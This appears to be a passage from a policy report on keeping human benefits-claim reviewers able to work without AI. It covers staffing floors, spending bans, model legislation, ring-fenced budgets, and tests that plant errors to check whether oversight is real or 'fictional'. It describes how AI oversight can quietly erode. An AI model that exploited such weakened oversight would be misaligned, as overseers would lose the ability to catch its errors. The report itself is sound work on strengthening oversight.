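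A fixed number also goes out of date. If the law requires at least fourteen reviewers and an office's caseload halves, the office may be paying for seven it doesn't need. If the caseload doubles, the office can comply and still have too few. Drafters can reduce this problem by requiring a capability instead, such as enough reviewers to decide a tenth of last year's claims without AI. That wording also suits an office where all 60 officers take turns at unaided review and no posts are reserved for it. However, somebody has to measure the capability, and the agency has a strong incentive to choose a measure that overstates it.

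The best wording probably combines a capability that grows and shrinks with the caseload with a small fixed minimum, below which a team cannot train newcomers or cover absences. The law also has to define which workers count. In December 2025, contractors would have met a floor of 25 "personnel" at the DHS civil rights office, and the department could drop them when their contracts ended.

### The eleven weeks when Congress stopped RIFs

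The most effective protection of the period was Section 120 of the Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026, a temporary spending law. It barred agencies from using federal money to start, announce or carry out most reductions in force (RIFs) from November 12, 2025, to January 30, 2026. GAO noted that it also voided the RIFs and notices agencies had issued since October 1.

The ban in section 120 worked because it left agencies little to interpret. Under the DHS statutes, a department could claim that a much smaller staff still performed every required function, but section 120 applied whether or not the posts were necessary. It also covered federal funds from any account, so a department couldn't avoid it by moving money around within a lump sum. Officials also had a personal reason to comply, because federal law provides for discipline, and criminal penalties in willful cases, when they spend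 money that Congress has told them not to spend. When the State Department tried in December to complete layoffs it had announced months earlier, a federal judge relied on the ban to stop them.

Congress could get the president to sign the ban because the same law ended a 43-day government shutdown. The ban was short because it was part of a bargain over temporary funding and expired with that funding. To extend it, supporters would have needed to win the same concession again, without a shutdown that the president wanted to end.

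Spending bans can last for many years. For well over a decade, Congress renewed a ban on new competitions in which contractors could bid for work that federal employees do. Each renewal was easier than passing the ban the first time because the text was already in the previous year's bill. A ban on spending money to shrink an AI-free review track could last in the same way, but it would end if Congress left it out for a single year.

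Section 120 had two other gaps. It came too late for the three DHS offices, whose staff had lost their jobs before October. It also applied only to RIFs, so an agency could comply fully and still lose its last unaided reviewers to retirement.

### How the military keeps its own repair shops

US law on military repair work is a better long-term model. The armed forces could pay private companies to do much of the maintenance on their aircraft, ships and vehicles, sometimes for less than it costs at government depots. But Congress requires the armed forces to keep the ability to do some of this work themselves, because in a war the companies might be too busy, charge too much or lack the right skills.

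Section 2464 of title 10 of the US Code is meant to maintain a "ready and controlled source of technical competence". It requires the secretary of defense to identify the repair capabilities that military plans depend on and the workload needed to sustain them. The department must do that work in government-owned facilities with government employees. It must also give these depots enough work in peacetime to keep them efficient and competent, while leaving room for a surge. Every two years it reports the required and actual workload in labor hours and explains any shortfall, and GAO checks the report.

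The requirement to supply work is the part most worth copying. If the law protected only the depots' buildings and posts, mechanics would have nothing to repair and would lose their skills. Reviewers who only wait for an AI failure would lose theirs in the same way. A review law on this model would require the agency to give its unaided reviewers a steady supply of live cases.

Section 2466 is a cruder rule, under which each military department can spend no more than half of its depot-level maintenance money on contractors. An equivalent rule for casework would require officers to decide half of all claims without AI, which would be very expensive. The office with 60,000 claims would need 50 officers for the 30,000 unaided decisions and 30 for the rest, or 80 instead of 60. If the law required unaided decisions on only a tenth of claims, the office would need 64. The cap makes sense for depots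 because in-house repair is not so much slower than contract repair.

Both sections leave the government some room. The secretary decides which capabilities are essential, and commercial items fall outside the rule. The half-and-half limit can be waived if national security requires it, but the department must tell Congress its reasons. The Air Force used such a waiver around 2000, when it was closing two depots and contractors were taking on more work.

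The depots also employ tens of thousands of people in particular congressional districts, whose representatives watch over these laws closely. A dozen claims reviewers spread across a benefits agency lack that political support, and drafting can't supply it, so a law protecting them has to rely more on automatic consequences and less on politicians noticing a breach.

### What the rules on AI require

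None of the three best-known sets of government rules on human oversight of AI requires an agency to keep people who can work without it, so an agency could follow the rules and still lose those people.

The European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk any tool that helps public bodies decide who receives essential public benefits. Article 14 will require suppliers to design such tools so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the tool's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output, stop the tool, and decide not to use it in a particular case. Under Article 26, the public body using the tool must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

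Article 14 is a weak basis for requesting money to keep caseworkers able to decide claims without the tool. A lawyer could reasonably argue that it implies this ability, because a caseworker who cannot decide a claim alone has no real freedom to set the tool aside. But the article mainly governs how suppliers design the tool, and an authority could comply by letting a caseworker set it aside and then leaving the claim in a queue.

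Article 14 requires redundancy in one case. When a system identifies someone from a distance, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt police and border authorities. But both people start from the machine's answer, so neither does an unaided review.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memo M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test and monitor such tools, train the people who operate them, ensure suitable human oversight, and give affected people access to human review and appeal where appropriate. If a tool does not meet the minimum, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. An agency may therefore have to switch off an important tool at short notice, but the memo does not require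 it to have anyone who could then do the work.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to protecting AI-free human review capacity. It sorts federal systems into four levels by their likely impact. At the upper two levels, a person must make the final decision, and the department needs continuity arrangements in case the system is unavailable. A department could meet the continuity requirement with staff who practice deciding cases by hand, but it could also use a backup server or a document. The directive doesn't set a number of staff or a test of their skill. It is also government policy, not a statute, so ministers can change it without going to Parliament.

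All three could close the gap with a small addition to their requirements that overseers be competent or trained. They could define competence to include deciding a sample of cases correctly without the tool. An agency could then no longer count people who can only approve what the tool proposes, though it might still have too few reviewers for an outage.

### Who can go to court

A legal duty is of limited use if nobody can enforce it, and in US federal courts this has been a serious obstacle to staffing cases. The employees who lose their jobs have the most obvious grievance, but Congress set up a separate system for federal employment disputes, ending at the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the government argues that staffing claims belong there. The board can decide whether an agency dismissed someone properly, but not whether the remaining staff can do what the law requires of the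 agency.

The leading case concerns the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. In February 2025, when the bureau had about 1,700 employees, its acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop work. A union and several other groups sued, and in March a district judge barred mass dismissals. In April an appeals panel relaxed the order, allowing the bureau to dismiss employees if it first made a "particularized assessment" that it could perform its legal duties without them. Within a week the bureau sent notices to nearly 1,500 employees. The judge intervened again, and the panel soon restored the full ban.

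That episode shows the risk of relying on a general duty to protect a review track. An agency that only has to assess its own staffing needs can decide within days that it needs almost no staff.

In August 2025 the same appeals panel ruled against the union by two votes to one. It held that employees' claims over lost jobs belonged in the separate employment system, and that the plaintiffs had not identified a single final decision that a court could review. The full appeals court set that ruling aside in December and heard the case again on February 24, 2026. The DHS case also involves a dispute over what counts as a reviewable decision. The nonprofits say they are challenging one act, the dissolution of March 21, 2025. DHS replies that it carried out a layoff followed by a continuing "realignment", and that a court should not supervise the realignment.

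A gradual loss of reviewers would be even harder to challenge. If an agency leaves each vacancy unfilled instead of abolishing the track, there may be no decision to contest. US courts can compel an agency to act when it has unlawfully failed to, but the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that this applies only to a specific action that the law requires. A duty to "fill ten posts by October 1" should meet that test, while a duty to "maintain adequate review capacity" probably would not.

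Plaintiffs must also show that the agency's conduct has concretely harmed them. In September 2025 an appeals court found that a group of states could not challenge the mass dismissal of probationary employees, GAO noted. Nonprofits have had mixed results. They cannot create a right to sue by spending money to oppose a policy, so the groups in the DHS case argue that the cuts made their ordinary work for clients slower and costlier. A Massachusetts nonprofit that serves crime victims won a preliminary order in June 2025 halting layoffs at the Education Department's civil rights office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Ordered to Undo Civil Rights Cuts (Correct)* (2025). In two other challenges to mass layoffs, the Supreme Court let the government go ahead while the cases continued. By the time such a case ends, the staff may have found other jobs.

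A legislature can make standing easier to establish, but it cannot remove the requirement by letting "any person" sue. A better approach is to give individuals a legal right to a decision made by a human without AI. An agency without reviewers would have to refuse requests for such a decision, and someone who asks for one and doesn't get it has suffered a harm that a court can recognize.

### A model clause

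The following clause combines the stronger options. Its figures suit the office with 60 officers and 60,000 claims a year, so a legislature would have to set its own.

> 1. The agency shall employ at least eight qualified reviewers, and enough to decide, without AI, one-tenth of the cases it received in the previous year.
> 2. A qualified reviewer is an employee who has decided live cases without AI in each of the last four quarters and who, in the past year, found at least 60 percent of the errors in a test taken without AI. Contractors and staff on loan do not count.
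> 3. Each year the agency shall decide at least one-twentieth of its cases, chosen at random, without AI.
> 4. The agency shall not spend money on a reduction in force, transfer or resignation offer that would take it below the minimum in paragraph 1.
> 5. If the agency falls below that minimum for any reason, it shall restore the minimum within twelve months and shall not extend AI to further kinds of case until it has done so. No hiring freeze applies to these posts.
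> 6. A person whom the agency refuses may request a new decision from a qualified reviewer who has not seen the AI output. If the agency does not give a new decision within 60 days, the person may ask a court to order one.
> 7. In an emergency, the head of the agency may suspend paragraphs 1 and 3 for up to 90 days by sending the legislature written reasons. Only the legislature may extend the suspension.
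> 8. The legislature shall review the figures in this section every five years. They remain in force until the legislature changes them.

The 60 percent in paragraph 2 is a detection floor of about half, plus a margin for skill that fades during a failure. The requirement of work in every quarter follows the same idea as the depots' peacetime workload. An office can meet the quarterly requirement with a separate team or by rotating all its officers, so managers can choose the cheaper arrangement.

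Paragraph 5 is there because of the Border Patrol. An agency that cannot recruit will fall below the minimum whatever the law requires, so the paragraph gives it a year to recover. It also gives managers a reason to hurry, because they would have to rebuild the capacity to work without AI before using AI more widely. This could backfire if the new tool is much better than the people it would replace, so a legislature might exempt tools that fix a known danger to the public.

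For the example office, the clause would require about four extra posts. Deciding 3,000 randomly selected claims without the tool takes five officers instead of the three needed with it, which adds two posts. If the office refuses 12,000 claims a year and a tenth of those claimants request a new decision, the 1,200 extra reviews add another two. The second figure is much less certain, since far more people might ask once they know they can. The estimate excludes tests and training.

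A determined government could still defy the clause, as DHS arguably defied the law on its detention ombudsman, but a court could recognize the breach more quickly. The judge would need a list of qualified reviewers and last year's caseload, and wouldn't have to decide how many people good oversight requires. The agency would also find it harder to claim that it was just working more efficiently, because the clause sets a minimum that efficiency gains from AI cannot reduce.

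The clause provides no money. If the legislature passes it without funding the four posts, the agency will have to take them from its other work.

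## Protecting the money and the posts

The four extra posts in the model clause would cost $800,000 a year at $200,000 per reviewer, the figure used in the earlier break-even calculation. If a legislature added that sum to the agency's general budget, managers could spend it on something more urgent. Ring-fencing prevents this by restricting the money to one purpose. The recent US cuts have tested several ways of ring-fencing funds.

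### A budget line of its own

The three oversight offices at DHS drew their money from a lump sum, so the department could shrink them without breaking any spending limit Congress had set. The inspectors general of large departments have their own appropriations, which only Congress can reduce. They can also object publicly to the amount the president requests for them. For example, the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that a 13 percent reduction for 2027 would "substantially inhibit" the office's work, according to Piper's *Weakening the watchdogs*, an analysis for the Partnership for Public Service.

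GAO has its own inspector general, whose budget request the head of GAO must pass on to Congress unchanged. She still wants a budget floor, a legal minimum for her funding, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Who Watches the Watchdog?* (2026). She has not accused GAO of interfering, but a new head is due to take over. Congress also doesn't have to grant her request.

A budget line suits a standby unit, because the unit's cost is mostly salaries. A rotation is harder to fund this way, because nobody does unaided review full time. The legislature could instead pay for each unaided decision. An officer who costs $200,000 a year decides 1,000 claims in that time with the tool, at $200 each, or 600 without it, at $333 each. Each randomly selected claim decided without the tool costs an extra $133, so 3,000 of them add $400,000. The 1,200 new decisions for people the office has refused are entirely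 additional work, so they cost the full $333 each, or another $400,000.

Under this arrangement, a manager who cancels unaided review days to clear a backlog loses the money for them. But paying per decision rewards officers for rushing, so the agency should get the money only if its reviewers pass their test for finding errors.

### Fees paid by the regulated

The FDIC gets its money from bank premiums rather than an annual appropriation, which protects it from shutdowns and from most budget fights in Congress. Its staff still fell by about a fifth in 2025, American Banker reported. The administration wanted a smaller workforce, and it could shrink the agency without touching the premiums.

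A benefits office can't reasonably charge people claiming money for food. It could put a levy on its AI suppliers, but a 5 percent levy would raise $800,000 only if the agency spent $16 million a year on AI. Suppliers would probably raise their prices to cover it, so the agency would end up paying. One advantage of the levy is that the money for unaided review would grow as the agency bought more AI.

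Fees are better suited to agencies that license companies' products, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but whoever pays for a review may gain influence over it. *FDA User Fee Talks Offer Clues On Upcoming Reforms* (Brossi, Werner and Reynolds, 2026) reports that the FDA agreed to meet performance goals and maintain specific staffing levels in return for drug-review fees. Companies want quick decisions and have less reason to pay for a second reviewer who might find a problem with their product.

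### A condition that makes cuts expensive

Fees also give a government a reason to reduce its own contribution. If companies pay an agency $10 million for extra reviewers and the legislature then cuts its appropriation by $10 million, the agency can't afford any extra reviewers. A maintenance-of-effort condition is meant to prevent this by making the fees depend on continued public spending.

Congress attached such conditions to the FDA's fees, which provided $3.3 billion of the agency's $6.9 billion budget in 2025, according to AgencyIQ's *Following layoffs, the future of FDA’s user fee programs*. Prescription drug fees are subject to two main tests. Congress must give the FDA at least as much for salaries and expenses as it did in 1997, after adjusting for inflation. The FDA must also spend a minimum amount of that public money on drug review, again based on 1997. The law allows a small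 shortfall on the spending test, but a larger one can prevent the FDA from using the fees.

In April 2025, the health department set out to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, which put the agency at risk of failing the spending test. Officials feared that with fewer salaries and contracts to pay for, the FDA would spend too little public money on reviews to be allowed to use the fees it had already collected. Reviews could then "grind to a halt", according to Axios' *FDA cuts threaten medical product review programs* (2025). The risk was probably greatest in the program for biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines. If the FDA missed that program's spending target, it might have to return money it had already spent. Pink Sheet's *Missing BsUFA Revenue Trigger Could Open US FDA Staff To Criminal Penalty* reported that staff could face a fine or jail.

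For prescription drugs, at least, the FDA determined that it had met the legal conditions for fiscal year 2025, and it explained why in that year's financial report. But those conditions didn't stop the layoffs, even though fees made up nearly half of the agency's budget. The people who ordered the cuts may not have known about the conditions, or they may have expected the FDA to find a way to comply.

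The condition also measures spending, which is a poor guide to whether the right people are still there. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that industry negotiators asked in February 2026 why the FDA's fee-funded payroll costs had risen in 2025 despite the staff cuts. Reviewers also depend on colleagues whom a narrow definition of review can leave out. Gibson Dunn's *FDA's User Fee Programs at a Crossroads* noted that the layoffs spared the inspectors but eliminated the office that arranged their travel.

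A legislature could adapt the idea by making an agency's AI budget depend on its unaided reviewers. Suppose an agency spends $6 million a year on AI and employs twelve such reviewers. If dropping one saves $200,000 but forfeits the whole $6 million, the penalty is too severe to be credible. Cutting off the AI would leave thousands of claimants waiting, so the legislature would almost certainly grant an exception. It would do better to take away two dollars of AI money for every dollar not spent on these reviewers. Leaving one post empty would then cost the agency $400,000, twice what it saved, without closing the office.

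### Exemption from automatic cuts

Since 1987, Australia has reduced most agencies' running costs by a small percentage every year under a policy called the efficiency dividend. The policy is based on the expectation that agencies will keep finding cheaper ways to do the same work. At the original rate of 1.25 percent, the reductions compound to 22 percent over twenty years (1 − 0.9875²⁰), before any increase for inflation. A team of twelve that was cut in proportion would shrink to about nine.

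A large department can absorb this by merging offices or winning money for new programs. A small agency with one fixed job has fewer options. In 2008 a parliamentary committee examined the effect on small agencies, including the Australian National Audit Office, which had warned that it would have to carry out fewer audits of government performance. The committee suggested exempting the first A$50 million of a small agency's funding, but the government did not make this the general rule. In 2020 the auditor-general again asked for more money to maintain the number of performance audits, and the following year's budget provided some.

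An AI-free review track has a stronger case for exemption from annual efficiency cuts than an audit office, because auditors can use better software to do the same work with fewer people. Reviewers who work without AI give up the main source of higher productivity, so an officer who decides 600 claims this year will probably decide about 600 next year. An annual cut would reduce the number of claims the track could handle. The exemption should cover only the reviewers, since the agency can still save money on their offices, payroll and training contracts.

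### A budget set by the legislature

To avoid a conflict of interest, ministers do not set the budget of Britain's National Audit Office (NAO), which examines how they spend money. The NAO submits its budget estimate to the Public Accounts Commission, made up mostly of members of Parliament who are not ministers. The commission takes advice from the Treasury but decides for itself what to put before the House of Commons. This arrangement doesn't guarantee that the budget will grow, and the NAO planned to cut its own costs after 2010, when departments were making deep cuts.

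The American equivalent, GAO, shows that a legislature may try to cut its own watchdog's funding. GAO works for Congress, but in 2026 the House Appropriations Committee advanced a bill to cut its budget by 25 percent, to $611.9 million, on what Roll Call reported was a party-line vote. Democrats said the committee was giving away its oversight authority. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that another bill in November instead proposed an increase of nearly 6 percent, which would give GAO roughly $250 million more than the committee's bill.

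An arrangement like the NAO's would be excessive for a dozen reviewers inside a benefits agency. They would be safer if Parliament moved them into the audit office, but they would lose daily contact with the claims they might have to take over. The rule for GAO's inspector general is easier to copy. Under a similar rule, the head of the track would write its budget request, and the agency would have to send it to the legislature unchanged, with any objections attached.

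### When the money arrives and the people leave

Congress has not cut funding for inspectors general on average since fiscal year 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service, yet the average Cabinet inspector general's office had lost about a fifth of its staff by May 2026. Pay rises explain little of this loss. Federal pay rose by about 2 percent in 2025 and 1 percent in 2026, so a flat budget would have paid for about 3 percent fewer people. The Partnership doesn't trace where the rest of the money went. Treasury's inspector general's office had lost 31 percent of its staff, but a House bill for 2027 would still provide $48 million, about the same as the year before (House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Financial Services and General Government Summary*).

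As Piper points out, Congress has to agree to a lower budget, but the administration can reduce staff by itself, through buyouts and unfilled posts. A hiring freeze then stops the office from spending its salary money on replacements. Dorgelo, Romig and colleagues (2025) report in *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* that the Social Security Administration's inspector general's office lost about 14 percent of its staff in six months, as trained auditors and investigators left or went to take claims in field offices. Dorgelo and colleagues are critics of the administration, and taking claims is useful work. But an agency that moves its unaided reviewers to other work in this way still pays their salaries without keeping its capacity for AI-free review.

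Vacancies are harder to reverse when salary money expires. If Congress funds salaries for one fiscal year and an office leaves four posts empty, it generally can't save that year's $800,000 to hire eight people the next. A legislature could let the review track carry unspent salary money forward, but only to hire and train reviewers. This would also weaken the incentive to spend leftover money on software before the fiscal year ends. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General has requested authority to carry over $4 million a year.

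### The blocked money of the inspectors general's council

An agency can also have money that it is not allowed to spend. Before US agencies can use an appropriation, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must release it in portions, a step called apportionment. This is meant to stop agencies from running out of money before the end of the year. In fiscal year 2026, OMB used this power to close a body that supports the government's watchdogs.

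The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency trains the staff of inspectors general, sets quality standards for their work and runs many of their websites. It looked financially secure. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* lists $22.5 million in planned spending for 2026, only $1.85 million of it from a new direct appropriation. The rest came mainly from more than 70 member offices. The council also held about $28 million in a fund that does not expire.

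On October 1, 2025, OMB released none of the council's funding. The council closed, and its websites went offline, including pages where people could report fraud. OMB gave reporters an openly political reason, saying that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan" and that the public would no longer fund them (MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council*). Two senior Republican senators, Collins and Grassley (2025), had already asked OMB to reverse the decision.

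OMB partly relented in mid-November and released $4.3 million. According to a lawsuit by three nonprofits, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), the money could be used only for limited purposes and only until January 30, 2026. At its planned rate, the council would have spent about $4.6 million in those eleven weeks, so the amount was close to normal. But several of the council's 34 staff had reportedly left by then, and releasing the money later could not undo that loss, since few people would accept a job funded for only eleven weeks.

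*Breaking Down OMB's Growing Use of Category C* (Ford and Lindgrensavage, 2026) reports that by March 2026 OMB was holding back 69 percent of the council's fund for future years, up from 43 percent at the end of the Biden administration. The earlier figure shows that setting some money aside is normal when a fund holds more than one year's spending. Ford and Lindgrensavage argue that the law allows OMB to do this for contingencies or savings, but not because it dislikes a program. The council's experience shows how OMB can block money, but the nonprofits' case is still listed as ongoing, so it is not yet known whether a court will stop it.

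GAO also rules on withheld funds. Between the start of the president's second term and February 2026, it found violations in five decisions and none in four others, according to Washington Technology's *Court orders OMB to publish more info* (2026). A ruling may come long after staff have left, and GAO cannot release the money itself. It can sue under the 1974 law on withheld funds, but the House bill that would cut its budget would also bar it from doing so.

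A clause that automatically releases a review track's money on the first day of each quarter could partly protect the track. The agency could then pay its reviewers without waiting for an official's approval. To withhold the money, the executive would need a legal reason and would have to act openly.

### The 2027 requests and what Congress has done

For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the president asked Congress to fund Cabinet inspectors general at an average of 12 percent below their 2024 level. Piper found that the requests were 28 percent lower for Interior and Justice and 21 percent lower for Commerce, but only 6 percent lower for Defense, 4 percent for State and 2 percent for Health and Human Services. The Senate had recently confirmed the president's choices for inspector general at Defense and Health and Human Services. This pattern is consistent with the president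 favoring friendly watchdogs, but two departments are too few to prove it.

The administration also expected the watchdogs to lose another 9 percent of their staff by the end of fiscal year 2027, on top of the 10 percent they lost in its first year. Staffing had already fallen to that level by May 2026, before the fiscal year began. The requested cuts would therefore mostly bring the budget into line with staff losses that had already happened. If Congress accepts them, the offices will no longer have the money to rebuild.

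Congress resisted similar requests for 2026. E&E News' *Congress tosses IGs a life preserver* reported that a spending package kept funding roughly level for the inspectors general at the Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy and Interior departments. Congress has not made a final decision for 2027. By late July, the House committee had approved all 12 regular spending bills, but the full House had passed only three (National Taxpayers Union's *House FY 2027 Appropriations Would Increase Spending Topline by $162 Billion*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five bills on November 16.

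None of the 12 had become law by the end of November, and the government was running on a temporary measure that expires on December 11, 2026 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Another temporary measure will probably follow, keeping funding at existing levels until February or March. This would postpone the proposed cuts to the inspectors general but would not require anyone to fill the empty posts.

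### A backup that the law required and nobody built

The opposite failure is to impose a legal duty without funding it. Loran-C was a network of ground-based radio transmitters that ships and aircraft used to find their position. It looked like duplication once the satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) did this better. But GPS signals are weak and easy to jam, and a team of independent experts had recommended upgrading Loran-C as a backup. The government decided to close it instead, expecting to save $190 million over five years, and the Coast Guard switched off the American signal in February 2010.

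In 2018 Congress changed its mind and required the Transportation Department to set up a land-based backup for the GPS timing signal, which telephone networks, power grids and banks use to synchronize their equipment. The system was supposed to be working within two years. But the duty was "subject to the availability of appropriations", and Congress did not provide the money to build the backup.

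The department tested equipment from 11 companies in 2020 and paid for further trials in 2024. In 2025, seven years after the law and fifteen years after the Coast Guard closed Loran-C, the country still had no national system like the one the law described. Because the condition had never been met, nobody had clearly broken the law.

The delay may not have been a mistake. RAND, a research organization, doubted in a 2021 study that the benefits of a single national backup would justify its cost, partly because many users have other ways to cope. But if Congress agreed, it could have repealed the requirement. Instead, the law lets politicians say they have dealt with the danger, though the country is no better protected than before.

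The same phrase in a law on unaided review would have the same effect. Deleting it would help in court, but an agency still couldn't pay reviewers without funding. The safest course is to pass the duty and its funding together, and to make later AI spending depend on both.

### What a fixed sum buys after five years

Even a fully funded track can shrink if its budget doesn't keep up with pay. Suppose a law provides exactly $2.4 million a year for twelve reviewers who cost $200,000 each. If pay and overheads rise by 3 percent a year, each reviewer costs $200,000 × 1.03⁵ = $231,855 after five years, and the money pays for

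$2,400,000 ÷ $231,855 = 10.4 reviewers.

The office can therefore employ ten full-time reviewers and perhaps one part-time. Nobody has voted for a cut, and the amount budgeted for the track is the same.

| Yearly growth in cost per reviewer | Reviewers after five years | Reviewers after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.9 | 9.8 |
| 3% | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 4% | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| 5% | 9.4 | 7.4 |

To keep all twelve reviewers while pay grows 3 percent a year, the legislature would have to provide $2.78 million in the fifth year, an increase of about $382,000. Indexing means raising the sum automatically by a published measure. The reviewers' own pay scale is a better measure than consumer prices. If the law uses consumer prices, and they rise 2 percent a year while pay rises 3 percent, the money will still cover only 11.4 reviewers after five years and 10.9 after ten.

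The legislature could also fund a set number of posts and let the budget office calculate the cost each year. That protects the number of reviewers if pay rises faster than expected and prevents the agency from keeping a surplus if it rises more slowly. The finance ministry will dislike this because the expense would no longer be fixed in advance. For twelve people, the uncertainty is small. If pay grew by 5 percent a year instead of 3, the fifth-year cost would be about $280,000 higher.

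### What ring-fencing costs everyone else

Protecting one team makes cuts deeper for others. Suppose an agency with a $12 million payroll has to save 10 percent, or $1.2 million. If the law protects $2.4 million for unaided reviewers, the saving must come from the other $9.6 million, a 12.5 percent cut. If other groups win similar protection and half of the payroll is protected, the rest loses 20 percent. The unprotected teams may be doing more valuable work but have had less success with legislators.

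The FDA has faced this problem. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reports that a House bill for 2026 would have given the agency enough total funding to keep its fees, but employees feared it would have to cut other programs to spend the required amount on reviews. A legislature can limit the damage by funding the track with additional money instead of reserving part of the existing budget. It should also cap the total share of an agency's budget that can be protected this way, so that supporters of each program must argue that theirs deserves protection more.

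Ring-fencing can also protect waste. A team that is sure of its money has less reason to improve, and Niskanen would expect its manager to resist any calculation showing that eight reviewers could do the work of twelve. The inspectors general's council has faced a similar complaint. *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that supporters of a bill to abolish the council cited a GAO finding that it often missed requirements when it investigated misconduct by inspectors general. The finding deserves an answer, but the bill would give the council's work to OMB, which had blocked the council's funding. A House committee approved the bill in summer 2026, and the full House had not scheduled a vote by late September, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026).

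An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider a protection that nobody would otherwise examine. The FDA's drug-fee program is authorized for five years at a time, and the current authorization ends in September 2027. Negotiations for the next one began almost two years earlier, which gives the FDA and drug companies time to argue over money and performance. Drug companies lose a great deal if the program lapses, so they will press Congress to renew it. But few people would lobby for claims reviewers, and a Congress that can't finish its regular spending bills on time could let their funding expire by accident.

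Recalculating the number of unaided reviewers every two years avoids much of that risk. The duty to keep them would stay in force, and a formula would set their number. The example office, which needs ten reviewers for 60,000 claims before allowing for departures, would need eight if claims fell to 48,000 and fifteen if they rose to 90,000. The number should change by no more than two posts a year, because an office can dismiss a reviewer much faster than it can train one.

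The legislature can't use a caseload formula to judge whether covering a tenth of claims was right in the first place. If the tool becomes more reliable or a second supplier can take over within hours, the office may need less protection, and the legislature should be willing to reduce it. It should be more cautious about treating a low error count as a reason to cut the track, since reviewers could be finding few errors either because the tool is working well or because they have stopped noticing its mistakes.

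## Reporting and tests that show whether the capacity still exists

When reviewers report few errors, an agency can find out why by planting some itself. If the reviewers catch most of the planted errors, the AI tool is probably working well, but if they miss most of them, the low count is weak evidence of that. Counting staff is much cheaper, but the number of reviewers can stay the same while they lose the ability to catch errors.

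### Ten reviewers on paper, three in practice

Suppose an office lists ten people as reviewers who can work without its AI tool. Three of them haven't decided a claim without the tool for a year. Two spend four days a week answering the telephone. One can't change a result without the approval of a supervisor who always agrees with the tool, and another reads the tool's draft before opening the file. All ten posts are filled, but only three of the reviewers are ready to review claims without AI.

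*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where people formally supervise an AI system but have no practical capacity to judge for themselves. They may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or any incentive to disagree. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common the problem is, but it suggests measuring three things: average review time per case, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and how often they override the system or escalate a case.

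Two of these measures, override rates and review times, are hard to interpret alone. If officers approve almost everything, the tool may be very good or the officers may have stopped reading, and Kasneci and Kasneci warn against confusing the two. A target for overrides wouldn't help, because officers could meet it by making trivial changes. Review time is useful mainly for spotting extremes. In the example office, an officer working without the tool decides 600 claims a year, which is more than three hours of working time per claim. A reviewer who regularly closes claims in 20 minutes is probably either skimming or using the tool. Planted errors give clearer evidence because the agency already knows the right answers.

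### A form with five lines

A legislature could learn most of what it needs from a one-page quarterly form. The entries below are for a team of ten in the office that receives 60,000 claims a year.

| Line on the form | Example entry | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Filled posts | 10 of 12, with 2 people able to retire this year | Vacancies that nobody is filling |
| Claims decided without AI this quarter | 1,050, with a range of 15 to 150 per reviewer | Reviewers who no longer practice |
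| Errors caught and good claims wrongly flagged, without AI | 50% and 5% | Fading skill or indiscriminate flagging |
| Time to take over the full caseload | Urgent claims in 2 days, all claims impossible with present staff | A contingency plan that nobody could carry out |
| Trainees due | 1 next quarter, 1 in three quarters | A team with no successors |

The range in the second line matters more than the total, because seven reviewers could decide all 1,050 claims while the other three lost their skills.

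Many offices would have to enter "impossible" in the fourth line, and they should then state how fast a backlog would grow. The example office receives 5,000 claims a month. Ten reviewers can decide 500 without the tool, so the backlog would grow by 4,500 a month. If all 60 officers could work without the tool, they would decide 3,000 and the backlog would grow by 2,000.

The office can check its answer only by switching the tool off. A one-day test is enough to find missing passwords and forms that no longer exist, but it won't show how people would cope in the tenth week without the tool. Gan and Gan argue that an exercise should test the whole period before help arrives, and they warn against relying on an impressive demonstration that had every resource available. An office can't easily give up its tool for a quarter, so it could have one team work without it for several weeks and see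 whether the team's speed and accuracy decline.

### How to run the detection test

The third line of the form requires a proper test. The procedure here follows Gan and Gan's proposal, adapted to a benefits office.

1. Name the error that reviewers must catch, such as undeclared earnings, and list the records they would still have if the tool failed.
2. Take 100 files that the reviewers haven't seen and plant one such error in each. Two experienced people from outside the team should agree on the right answer.
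3. Choose at least 100 clean files and have the same people confirm that they contain no error.
4. Put all the files into the reviewers' ordinary queue, unmarked and without any AI output. Somebody outside the team must stop any payment or letter that would result from a planted case.
5. Count the share of planted errors that the reviewers catch (the hit rate) and the share of clean files they wrongly flag (the false-alarm rate).
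6. Combine the two rates into a single score, the sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d prime").

The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. A reviewer who catches 50 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of good files has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. Someone who flags files at random has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, so their d′ is zero.

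| Errors caught | Good files wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1.645 |
| 79% | 20% | 1.645 |
| 60% | 5% | 1.90 |
| 60% | 20% | 1.10 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 5% | 2.93 |

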